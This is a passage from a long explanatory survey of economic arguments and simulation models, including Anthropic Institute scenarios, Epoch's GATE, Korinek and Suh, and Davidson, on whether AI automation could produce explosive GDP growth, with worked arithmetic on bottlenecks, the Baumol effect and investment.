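*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most general treatment. In its model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The same economists restate this condition in a World Commerce Review column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, as a requirement that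 each dollar spent on running AI eventually return more than a dollar of output.

A simple simulation is fitted to recent trends in AI, including growth of about 140% a year in the staff of AI laboratories. It reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and other sectors are only 5% automated. Tasks that AI cannot yet do don't change this result, provided that automation advances fast enough. So growth in the model can explode without robots taking over most production. But the six years don't start today, because the simulation assumes that AI already does all software research.

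### Computing power, experiments and time

AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs took 10%. If chips for experiments are scarce, extra AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results. Attempts to measure how well additional researchers can make up for fewer experiments have been inconclusive. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, so it cannot settle whether a chip shortage would hold back research.

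Gains from better software may also depend on having more chips. Improvements in training methods have brought gains of about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, progress in software might stall. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the gap, which is that companies expecting more chips each year have little reason to look for methods that work well without them. If chips became scarce, researchers might look for such methods and find them.

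More chips also do not remove the need to do some things in order. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test improvements, and each round builds on the last. The standard equation ignores this limit, so it implies that enough researchers could achieve any speed of progress.

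Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which better tools can raise. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly but still faster than technology, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate. Nobody has good estimates of which case applies. AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share their work immediately. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal but not remove it.

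Outside software, research also depends on the physical world. Trammell and Korinek point out that much improvement comes from "learning by doing", when firms discover problems and solutions as they make and use things. Even a huge number of brilliant AI researchers might then lack new information to work with. However, accurate simulations can replace some physical tests, and a larger economy generates more experience to learn from. But if research relies on that experience, its speed depends on the growth of production, which changes more slowly than software.

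Low profits could also hold back research. An inventor earns a return only until someone finds something better, so very fast progress would leave less time to recover the cost of each invention. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which AI speeds up one stage of innovation, which shortens each product's profitable life so much that overall growth falls. Companies building AI have kept increasing their research spending, even though newer models quickly replace older ones.

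### Faster AI progress without faster GDP growth

An explosion in AI software might not show up in GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise output across the economy. The software loop requires only narrow ones. AI learns most easily when a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming, mathematics and the design of training methods. Much paid work can't be checked this way, and AI may need data that only real workplaces can supply to improve at it.

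AI could become extraordinarily good at solving mathematical problems while most businesses changed slowly. Among recent AI results, Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Such a proof adds almost nothing to measured output. GDP growth would accelerate only if gains in software kept leading to gains in broad capability, and Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term.

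Narrow progress could still become broad. A system working only to improve its benchmark scores might discover a way for AI to learn new jobs from a few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere. Trammell and Korinek similarly argue that the surge caused by automated research in general might be temporary by itself, but would bring forward the date when machines could do every kind of work. From then on, growth could come from machines that build more machines.

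## Why bottlenecks can hold growth down

An economy that automates most of its work can grow far more slowly than one that automates all of it. Tasks that still need people, or inputs that stay scarce, can become bottlenecks that limit total output however good AI gets at everything else. Charles Jones (2026) calls these bottlenecks "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* and argues that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

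*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post about a later article by Jones, quotes two of his examples of bottlenecks. The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 because a seal failed, although the rest of the machine worked. Today's desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Over that half-century, computing power doubled about every two years, while American output per person kept growing at about 2% a year.

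### When part of the work becomes free

A small example shows where the fourfold rise in Trammell and Korinek's model comes from. Suppose ten workers each do one of ten equally important tasks, and each task yields one unit. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, then 1/(total output) equals the average of 1/(output of each task). That average starts at 1, so total output does too.

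AI then begins to do five of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. For those five, 1/(output) drops to zero, so the average falls to 0.5 and total output doubles to 2. The five workers who did those tasks move to the other five, which now yield two units each. The average falls to 0.25, and total output doubles again to 4.

In general, making a share *s* of the work free multiplies output per worker by 1/(1 − *s*)². One factor of 1/(1 − *s*) arises because the free tasks no longer limit output, and the other because the workers who did them can move to the remaining tasks.

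| Share of work that becomes free | Output per worker | Yearly growth from this if it takes 10 years | If it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 times | 7% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4 times | 15% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 100 times | 58% | 17% |

These gains raise the level of output but speed up growth only temporarily. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), Baily, Byrne and colleagues compare this kind of gain to the light bulb, whose boost to growth faded once nearly everyone had adopted it. For automation alone to keep growth at 30%, the work left to people would have to shrink by about 12% every year, halving roughly every five years.

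The formula leaves out limits on capital, so an economy without enough chips and robots will gain less than the table shows. It also assumes that a former accountant can do a plumber's job as well as a plumber. If the released workers produced nothing elsewhere, making half the work free would only double output. A lower elasticity also shrinks the gain. At 0.3, making half the work free multiplies output by 2.7, even if every released worker finds an equally productive job.

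### The Baumol effect

Bottlenecks also arise from what people buy. Suppose the output of one good doubles every year while everything else grows by 2%, and the good takes 40% of spending. Total growth is then 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 2%, or about 41%. As the good becomes abundant, its price falls and people spend a larger share of their money on other things. Once its share of spending falls to 5%, total growth is 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 2%, or about 7%, even though the good's output is still doubling every year.

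This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. The good's share can fall quickly. If the elasticity of substitution between the good and everything else is 0.5, its relative price drops to about a quarter each time its relative quantity doubles. If that quantity doubled every year, the good's share would fall from 40% to 5% in about four years.

Clothing went through a similar but slower change, as Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* (2024) describes. People in the nineteenth century owned only one or two changes of clothes, so they bought far more as prices fell, and the textile industry grew rapidly. By the mid-twentieth century most Americans had full closets, so further price cuts reduced the share of income they spent on clothes. They spent the savings on health care, education and recreation, where productivity rises slowly. An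 industry can therefore add a lot to growth for a time before its share of spending shrinks.

Calculations per dollar of computing cost have grown by more than 30% a year, according to an economist quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. While computing has become far cheaper, things that improve slowly, such as fixing a broken window or a broken limb, have stayed expensive and come to dominate the economy. Benjamin Jones, a Northwestern University economist who has worked with Charles Jones, made the same point about technology in general in his review of Davidson's report, writing that the better technologies get, "the more we are left struggling with what those technologies don't do".

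New goods can weaken the effect of bottlenecks. Korinek told Understanding AI that much of the growth from advanced AI would come from better quality and new products instead of larger quantities. People who have enough clothes may still want a medical treatment or a form of entertainment that does not exist yet. Growth stays fast only if machines can make those new things too.

### Weak links in the American economy

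Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much past automation contributed to growth. Official statistics do not record which tasks machines do, so in what they call a "heroic measurement", they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share of tasks left to people therefore shrank by about 1.7% a year, far too slowly to produce explosive growth.

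They concluded that automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Within a given task, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened, because the remaining human tasks would have held back the rest. These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

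Jones and Tonetti then asked what would happen if AI could do some kinds of work in unlimited quantities. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and at an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Work done at a computer accounts for about a third of GDP, and at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, an unlimited amount of it would raise GDP by 18%. Those figures assume that the workers AI replaces don't take other jobs. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, with the same amount of capital, the gain would be about 48% instead of 18%. Even that would be a one-time gain, and far smaller than people tend to imagine when they picture AI doing all office work.

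They simulated two futures in which new ideas lead to more automation and automation leads to more ideas. In the first, machines improve as fast as they have across American business since 1950. Growth rises only to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without any acceleration. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

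The second simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate, so its dates are better read as counts of years since fast automation began. The March 2026 draft says its numbers may change, and they have. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a blog post from July 2026, cites growth of 13% by 2040 as the fastest case.

Jones and Tonetti also varied the share of tasks that machines can never do. If that share is 3%, growth in the first future eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, whereas if it is zero, growth eventually explodes. Yet the two paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so on their numbers, the speed of automation matters much more to anyone alive today than whether a few tasks will always need people.

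Critics mostly dispute that speed. The Bayesian Investor blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists and AI researchers to the weight economists give to weak links. Davidson and his co-authors accept in World Commerce Review that bottlenecks cause "endogenous dampening", meaning that each additional AI worker adds less to output than the last, but they calculate that automating new tasks fast enough can offset it. Even then, if the feedback is only just strong enough for an explosion, its effect on output may take decades to appear.

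### Automating the whole economy quickly

Moll and Imas agree that growth theory does not rule out double-digit growth. But they argue that such growth requires five assumptions to all hold at once, and they have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

The first assumption is that AI will quickly automate work across the whole economy. AI can become very capable without doing so, because jobs usually combine many tasks. The economist Luis Garicano, interviewed in William Blair's *The Work AI Cannot Reach*, starts from the principle that "the task is not the job". An AI system that writes a contract does not replace the lawyer, who still has to find out what the client wants and persuade the other side to sign.

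Partial automation could still have large effects if it came quickly. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the GATE simulation can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating closer to 50-70% of them. The formula above gives a similar result only if the whole 30% becomes free within about four years. A much slower rollout would add only modestly to ordinary growth.

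Regulation could slow the rollout or reserve some work for people permanently. Suppose that laws kept a fifth of all work for people, and that chips and robots were plentiful. Whether the economy could still grow fast would depend on how well the people released from other jobs could do the reserved ones:

| Elasticity between tasks | Rise in output if released workers do the reserved jobs equally well | Rise if they cannot do them at all |
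|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 times | 5 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 2 times |

Over 15 years, a 25-fold rise would mean growth of about 24% a year, while a twofold rise would mean less than 5%. A permanent bottleneck therefore caps output but may still allow a decade or more of very fast growth. In his exchange with Benjamin Jones, Davidson conceded that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth but argued that it could be explosive until then. The lower figures show how much his argument depends on retraining. Reserved jobs are likely to require a licence or long experience, so the workers whom AI displaces may not be able to fill them soon.

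### Goods that stay scarce

People must also keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. Moll and Imas think messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", services that people value partly because another person provides them, could prevent this. Imas and Trammell discuss this "relational sector" in the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the work people do. Coffee machines already make excellent coffee, but many customers pay for a barista. Few parents would leave a toddler with a robot, however competent it was.

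If these services came to dominate spending, total growth would be slow even if the rest of the economy grew extremely fast. Suppose machine-made output grew by 30% a year while human services did not grow at all. The economy would grow by 15% if half of spending went to human services, and by 3% if 90% did. Erdil replies in Understanding AI that explosive growth does not require AI to do every task. When the price gap becomes large enough, people often accept an imperfect substitute, as shops do when rising wages lead them to install self-checkout machines. Nobody knows how far people would accept substitutes for child care or friendship, because nobody has ever had that choice at a price near zero.

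Land is harder to replace. A reader of the same article imagined a large house that AI designs for $5,000 and machines build for $25,000, on a city plot costing $750,000 where the law forbids apartments. Making the design and construction free would cut the total price by less than 4%. Erdil points out that people do not use most of the Earth's land. The unused land helps with factories and solar farms, which can go almost anywhere, but much less with homes near jobs and schools. Land for those homes is scarce partly because of zoning rules that governments could change.

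Energy is a tighter limit in the short run than in the long run. International agencies expect the electricity use of data centres to roughly double by 2030, and Haver Analytics notes that grids are already strained. In the long run, however, Erdil says people use only about 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. If energy use rose in step with output, an economy growing by 30% a year would need all of that sunlight after about 35 years, against more than 450 years at 2% growth. The supply of solar energy would therefore not prevent a couple of decades of explosive growth, but it would rule out a century of it unless each unit of output came to need far less energy.

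Some limits do not depend on resources. Benjamin Jones observes that self-driving cars still get stuck in traffic, and the economist Samuel Hammond notes that you "can't cure cancer twice". Erdil replies that growth at today's pace would eventually reach such limits too, so explosive growth may just reach them sooner.

### Demand, saving and cyberattacks

Someone must also buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it. The economist Diane Coyle, in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), criticises studies of AI for concentrating almost entirely on productivity, when growth also depends on whether new technologies meet people's needs. Imas discusses the writer Martin Ford's more pessimistic argument in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* Ford believes that a mass-market economy must decline once machines take most jobs, because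 the workers who lose their wages are also its customers.

Ford's argument is incomplete, since the wages that workers lose become income for the owners of machines. Demand falls short only if the owners neither spend nor invest that income. They might well spend and invest too little for a time, particularly if they expect few customers. But if owners reinvested most of their income, the economy could grow very fast while most households gained little.

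How much people save matters as much as the demand for goods. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) covers a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania in which which of the two rates results depends on how saving responds. The formula *sA* − *d* shows why the gap can be so wide. With robots that cost a tenth of a worker's yearly output, growth is 28% when people invest a quarter of output and 8% when they invest a tenth. Fernández-Villaverde also finds substantial losses for hand-to-mouth households, which gives Ford's worry some support even in a growing economy.

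Moll and Imas count cyberattacks that destroy economic value as a separate risk. Charles Jones explains why the danger could arrive before the benefits. If production is like a chain, strengthening one link does little, but breaking one can stop everything. An AI system that is superhuman only at software could therefore add little to GDP and still let a criminal cripple the financial system. An attack that destroyed a tenth of a year's output would cut that year's growth from 12% to about 1%. The economy could recover the next year, so the direct damage would keep average growth low only if attacks were repeated or got worse. But even a single bad attack might slow growth for longer by making governments and firms more cautious about using AI.

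### Automated research and full automation

The fifth assumption is that AI makes technology improve explosively by taking over research. Research has weak links too. Charles Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI may eventually make those choices too, and if recent trends in AI software continue, it could plausibly do so years before robots can do most physical work.

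Moll and Imas require all five assumptions to hold, which is probably too strict here. Once capable robots exist, an economy can grow at double-digit rates by building more of them, with no further inventions. Explosive research progress would matter mostly for developing such robots within the 10 to 15 years Moll and Imas consider.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine counterarguments to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI do what its developers intend, and concluded that these do not decisively rule it out. In the first version of *Explosive growth from AI automation*, they judged most of the objections unlikely to be decisive but warned against high confidence. They left open how strictly governments would regulate AI, how much physical bottlenecks would matter, how fast automation could go and how valuable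 abilities beyond the human level would be.

Objections that are each unlikely to be right can together make explosive growth unlikely. If each of the nine had a 10% chance of preventing it, and the chances were independent, there would be only a 39% chance that none of them did. The chances are surely not independent, because AI good enough to automate most research would also help to design robots, find substitutes for scarce materials and make its own behaviour more reliable. This makes overcoming several obstacles at once more likely than multiplying the separate chances would imply. But such AI would help much less with regulation, which depends on politics, or with people's preference for human company.

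All of these bottlenecks weaken as automation nears completion. In the formula for free work, raising automation from 90% to 95% increases the gain from 100-fold to 400-fold, and at 99% it is 10,000-fold. At 100% the formula gives infinite output, which means only that something other than human labour has become the limit. Economists' models also become less trustworthy this far from the conditions they were built for, as Matt Clancy cautioned in *The Great Inflection?*, his debate with Besiroglu in Asterisk.

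Firms also have a strong incentive to automate the remaining human tasks, because those tasks become very expensive when machines do almost everything else. In Jones and Tonetti's full-automation case, firms replace people in each task as soon as wages rise far enough to make machines cheaper, and eventually no tasks are left for people.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo asks which tasks have to be automated for growth to continue. He calls a task bottleneck work if output cannot keep growing without it, and supplementary work if it can. If AI can do everything and computing power keeps increasing, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Human baristas, for example, would not hold back growth as long as customers would accept ever more of other things in place of coffee shops. In the long run, output would grow as fast as computing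 power.

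## Simulations that put numbers on AI-driven growth

Growth theory shows which conditions would produce fast growth, but it does not give a rate for any particular year. To calculate one, economists put numbers on how much work AI can do, how quickly firms adopt it and how fast they can build the equipment it needs, then work out the economy's path step by step. Four such models appeared between 2023 and 2026, with growth rates ranging from about 2% a year, the normal rate, to more than 30%.

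### Three scenarios for 2030

The newest model comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) simulates the American economy month by month up to the start of 2030. Charles Jones, who wrote about weak links, is a co-author. In the model, AI affects only the tasks of managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, who make up about 62% of workers. Electricians, cooks and everyone else work as before, because the model leaves out advances in robots. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the work that AI does not do holds back the rest.

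The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) depends on the share of paid work that AI could do, the share of that work firms actually give it, and how much cheaper each piece of work becomes. In the middle scenario, called "substantial", AI could do 30% of paid work by 2030 and firms use it for 40% of that, so AI takes part in 12% of the economy's work. The cost of this work falls by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36%. Since workers earn 60% of national income, TFP rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3%.

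GDP rises by 8.3%, more than twice as much. Automation makes equipment more useful, so firms buy more of it, and the capital stock ends up 14% larger than it would be without AI. That extra capital accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in GDP.

The first five rows of the table are assumptions, and the rest are results for the start of 2030. Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year, workers would receive 60% of income and unemployment would be 3.8%.

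| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work that AI could do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work firms give to AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Paid work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Rise in productivity on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers instead of helping them | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
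| GDP growth over the last 12 months | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Output does not double in any of the scenarios. Even in the extreme one, GDP at the start of 2030 is 49% above its 2024 level, compared with 13% without AI. On its website, Anthropic nevertheless writes in *What will our economic future look like?* that growth would reach 15% a year and that the economy would then double every 4.5 years. At 15% a year, doubling takes 5 years. The figures differ because the economists measure growth as a change in logarithms. Their 15.4% equals 16.6% in ordinary terms, a rate at which the economy does double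 in 4.5 years. Both doubling times assume that growth stays this high, but the model reaches the rate only in its final year.

The extreme scenario puts US GDP in 2030 at $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices, almost exactly the $44 trillion that Jack Clark forecast at the IMF meetings. Clark helped to direct the project, so his forecast was probably this scenario, already adjusted for inflation.

That scenario requires AI's share of work to more than double every year. The economists estimate that in mid-2026 AI could do 14% of paid work and firms used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. Reaching 30% by the start of 2030 would take a 21-fold increase in three and a half years. The substantial scenario requires a roughly ninefold increase and the modest one a threefold increase. The 14% estimate is conservative because it gives half weight to work that AI only assists with, counts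 tasks with little AI use as zero and relies on data from late 2025.

The supply of capital matters almost as much. The economists assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting equipment, which makes GDP in the extreme scenario 32% higher than without AI. If the capital stock grew by only 1%, GDP would be 21% higher. If firms could get any amount of capital at today's price, GDP would be 43% higher.

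### Why workers gain so little

In the extreme scenario, the economy is 32% larger than it would be without AI, but workers as a group earn almost the same amount. Their share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and 45% of 132 is about the same as 60% of 100. Owners of capital receive nearly all the extra income, which leaves them with 81% more than they would have had.

Workers outside offices do well because AI makes their labour comparatively scarce. Cognitive workers lose, and moving to other jobs is hard. The economists assume that an unemployed office worker looking for a job in the other group searches only 4% as effectively as someone already in it, compared with 17% in normal times. Cognitive unemployment therefore reaches 17.9%. This figure also depends on how quickly pay adjusts. If wages fell immediately to the level at which firms would hire everyone, cognitive unemployment would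 be only 2.6%, but cognitive pay would be 42% lower than without AI. The economists calculate that a yearly transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, would fully compensate these workers.

### The small effect of automated research

Research adds little to AI-driven growth in this model. The share of GDP spent on research follows the same path with or without AI, so when AI makes GDP 32% larger, the research budget is 32% larger too. With returns to research of about 0.35, that would eventually raise the stock of ideas by around 10%, but the gain takes decades, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6% larger than without AI.

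The economists think this is probably a lower bound. In their model, new ideas make people more productive but do not improve AI itself, so the loop in which AI speeds up AI research cannot occur. If AI companies expect such a loop, a user has to account for it by assuming that AI's abilities improve faster. The model therefore provides no evidence against self-reinforcing acceleration. Korinek also co-wrote the paper with Davidson and Halperin in which this loop can make growth explode.

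### What the public's answers imply

The economists also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 through the polling firm Morning Consult. Respondents answered five questions about when AI will match professionals at eight tasks, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will need to find a new occupation. The economists then ran the model with each person's answers, so respondents didn't have to forecast GDP themselves.

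The median respondent expects AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, including running a small online business with no employees, but expects people to use it for only 40% of what it can do. These answers imply GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and growth of 5.3%, close to the substantial scenario. But the answers of the middle half of respondents imply growth ranging from 3% to 10%.

The results come from the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. The others answered about 2027 or were unsure about at least one question. The wording of the first question may also have raised the result. Cognitive workers expect AI to be able to do the work in 27% of their own working hours by 2030, while their answers about the eight tasks imply 71%. If the lower figure is right for cognitive work in general, AI could do about 17% of all paid work, which is less than in the modest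 scenario. The public's median is therefore better evidence of what people think AI can do in general than of what they think will happen at work.

### The reviewers' criticisms

Eighteen economists commented on a draft, among them Acemoglu, Moll, Restrepo and Tonetti. Anthropic lists the objections it has not yet addressed. Some reviewers doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Reviewers also noted that the model does not follow individual workers, so it gives only a rough idea of what losing a job would cost them.

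Several of the omissions make the high scenario look smoother than it would be in practice. Axios points out in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* that the model leaves out recessions, political opposition to data centres, and the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and so cause further layoffs. With unemployment near 12%, that last effect could be large. Leaving out robots works in the other direction, and it is the main reason the economists stop at 2030.

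### Letting investment follow the expected reward

Epoch AI's GATE model covers the whole world and has no fixed date at which AI reaches a given ability. Instead, the path of AI depends on how much the world spends on it. *GATE* (2025) describes the loop in three steps:

1. Spending on chips, chip design and software research increases "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software.
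2. Part of this computing trains larger AI systems, which can do more kinds of work. Each tenfold increase in training adds about the same share of tasks. The rest of the computing runs "digital workers" on the tasks that AI can already do.
3. Digital workers raise output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

The researchers solve the model for an imaginary planner who knows how AI will develop and divides output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over time. They assume that building quickly costs more, especially for chips, that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, and that workers who lose their jobs to AI move freely to other work.

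With the default inputs, growth passes 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Adding three obstacles slows growth. AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so invest too little, investors see an even chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never find other work. With all three, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive at around full automation. The prediction of fast growth therefore does not depend on workers changing jobs easily or on investors being certain that automation will continue.

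The model's weak point is investment. In its default run, the optimal AI investment in 2025 is $25 trillion, almost a quarter of world output and more than a hundred times the roughly $200 billion that major AI firms spent in 2024. Even when the researchers assumed that developers captured too little value and investors were uncertain, the figure fell only to about 15% of world output. Epoch AI suggests explanations for the gap, such as fear of regulation, doubts about robots and errors in the model, but cannot say which matters most. Its researchers also consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

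They still think the simulations should make confident sceptics less sure of themselves, partly because people criticise GATE from both sides. Sceptics say it leaves out slow adoption, robots and the market power of AI firms, while some AI researchers object that it rules out very fast, self-reinforcing improvement in software. It also keeps all technology outside AI constant, so AI cannot help discover better medicines or building methods. These omissions could make the long-run growth figures too low, but they don't explain why the forecast for 2025 was too high. Something in the model makes growth in the early years far too fast, so its dates deserve little weight.

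### Earlier models of full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) assume a date when AI will be able to do all human work, rather than predict one, and work out what follows. In their model, tasks differ in how much computing they require, and machines take over the more demanding ones as computing improves. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

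In their business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Long-run growth equals that rate divided by one minus the elasticity, or 0.01 / 0.5 = 2% a year, which matches the growth of rich countries over the past century. In two other scenarios, machines can do everything after 20 years or after five, a range based on a 2023 forecast by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Growth eventually settles at 18% a year in both. In a fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of work but leaves many hard tasks to people. Wages collapse, then recover after about nine years, once firms have built enough equipment to make workers scarce again.

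The 18% follows from four inputs. Each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, and 10% of capital wears out each year. Households value consumption 4% less for each year they have to wait. Their "risk aversion", which measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a large rise later, is 2. Growth is then (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.18.

These inputs imply that households save 56% of output, more than twice the usual rate. If they saved 25%, the formula *sA* − *d* would give growth of only 0.25 × 0.50 − 0.10, or 2.5%, even though machines did all the work. At today's average yield of about 33 cents, the same households would choose growth of about 9.5%. Korinek and Suh's 18% therefore illustrates what full automation could do, but other reasonable inputs would give very different rates.

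They also tested the effect of a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income. Growth then fades and eventually stops, because this version has no general improvement in technology to offset the scarcity. In another extension, AI automates research too, and output can become infinite. Depending on the assumptions, growth in the paper is zero, 2%, 18% or infinite.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute. He then simulated how fast the world would supply it, with AI helping to improve chips and software. In the simulation, the transition took about three years, according to *Davidson on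 Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the report.

A 10,000-fold rise in three years means growth of about 21-fold a year. The computing power behind leading AI systems had been growing about fourfold a year when Korinek and Suh wrote, and software efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, for a combined tenfold. At that pace the gap would close in four years, so Davidson's answer requires only a moderate acceleration. The size of the gap is much less certain than the speed at which the world could close it. The model's date for full automation also depends heavily on its inputs. According to a comment under the *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* on LessWrong, the date is 2027 with the "aggressive" inputs and 2040 with the "best guess" ones.

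### Which assumptions cause the differences

| Model | Work that AI can do | Investment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute, modest to extreme (2026) | Office work only; AI takes part in 4%, 12% or 30% of all work by 2030 | Capital grows 3% for each 1% rise in its price | Growth of 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% by 2030 |
| GATE, default inputs (2025) | Any task, with enough computing | A planner invests the best amount, $25 trillion in 2025 | Above 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks; above 30% at about 50-70% |
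| GATE with three obstacles (2025) | The same, but displaced workers find no other work | Less, because of doubt and uncaptured value | 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual (2024) | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Households choose | About 2% |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation (2024) | Everything after 5 or 20 years | Households end up saving 56% of output | 18% |
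| Davidson (2023) | All cognitive tasks, after 10,000 times more effective compute | Rises as AI improves | About three years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |

The elasticity of substitution, which economists argue about most, explains little of the gap between forecasts of 2% and 30% growth, because the models use similar values. It is 0.5 in the Anthropic Institute's model and in Korinek and Suh's, and about 0.6 in GATE. If 30% of work became free, output per worker would eventually double at 0.5 and reach about 2.5 times its current level at 0.6.

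How the models treat physical work matters more. In the Anthropic Institute's model, AI can never do more than 62% of paid work. In GATE, tasks differ only in how much computing they need, so enough chips can automate plumbing as well as bookkeeping. Anyone who expects capable robots within a few years has a reason to prefer GATE's assumption, and anyone who expects them much later should distrust its results for high levels of automation.

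The time it takes firms to adopt AI is just as important. Growth is about 15% when AI does 30% of the work in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, and above 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks in GATE. The models therefore give fairly similar growth rates at a similar level of automation. GATE reaches that level much sooner because its firms use AI for a task as soon as AI can do it, and because its planner spends trillions of dollars at once.

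A simulation can show whether a set of assumptions is consistent and which of them the result depends on, but not how likely they are. Korinek and his colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had been built independently. Korinek worked on two of the four, and GATE takes its estimate of the returns to chip research from Davidson. All four build on the same theory, in which machines take over tasks one by one, so if that theory leaves out something important, they will all be wrong in the same way.

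Their inputs can still be compared with what happens. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities, use and effect on productivity are growing. GDP will take longer to show which path the economy is on, because almost all of the gap between the three scenarios opens after 2027. Until then, the share of work that firms give to AI is a better indicator. In the extreme scenario, that share would have to rise from 1.4% in mid-2026 to more than 3% by mid-2027.

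## How fast output has doubled in the past

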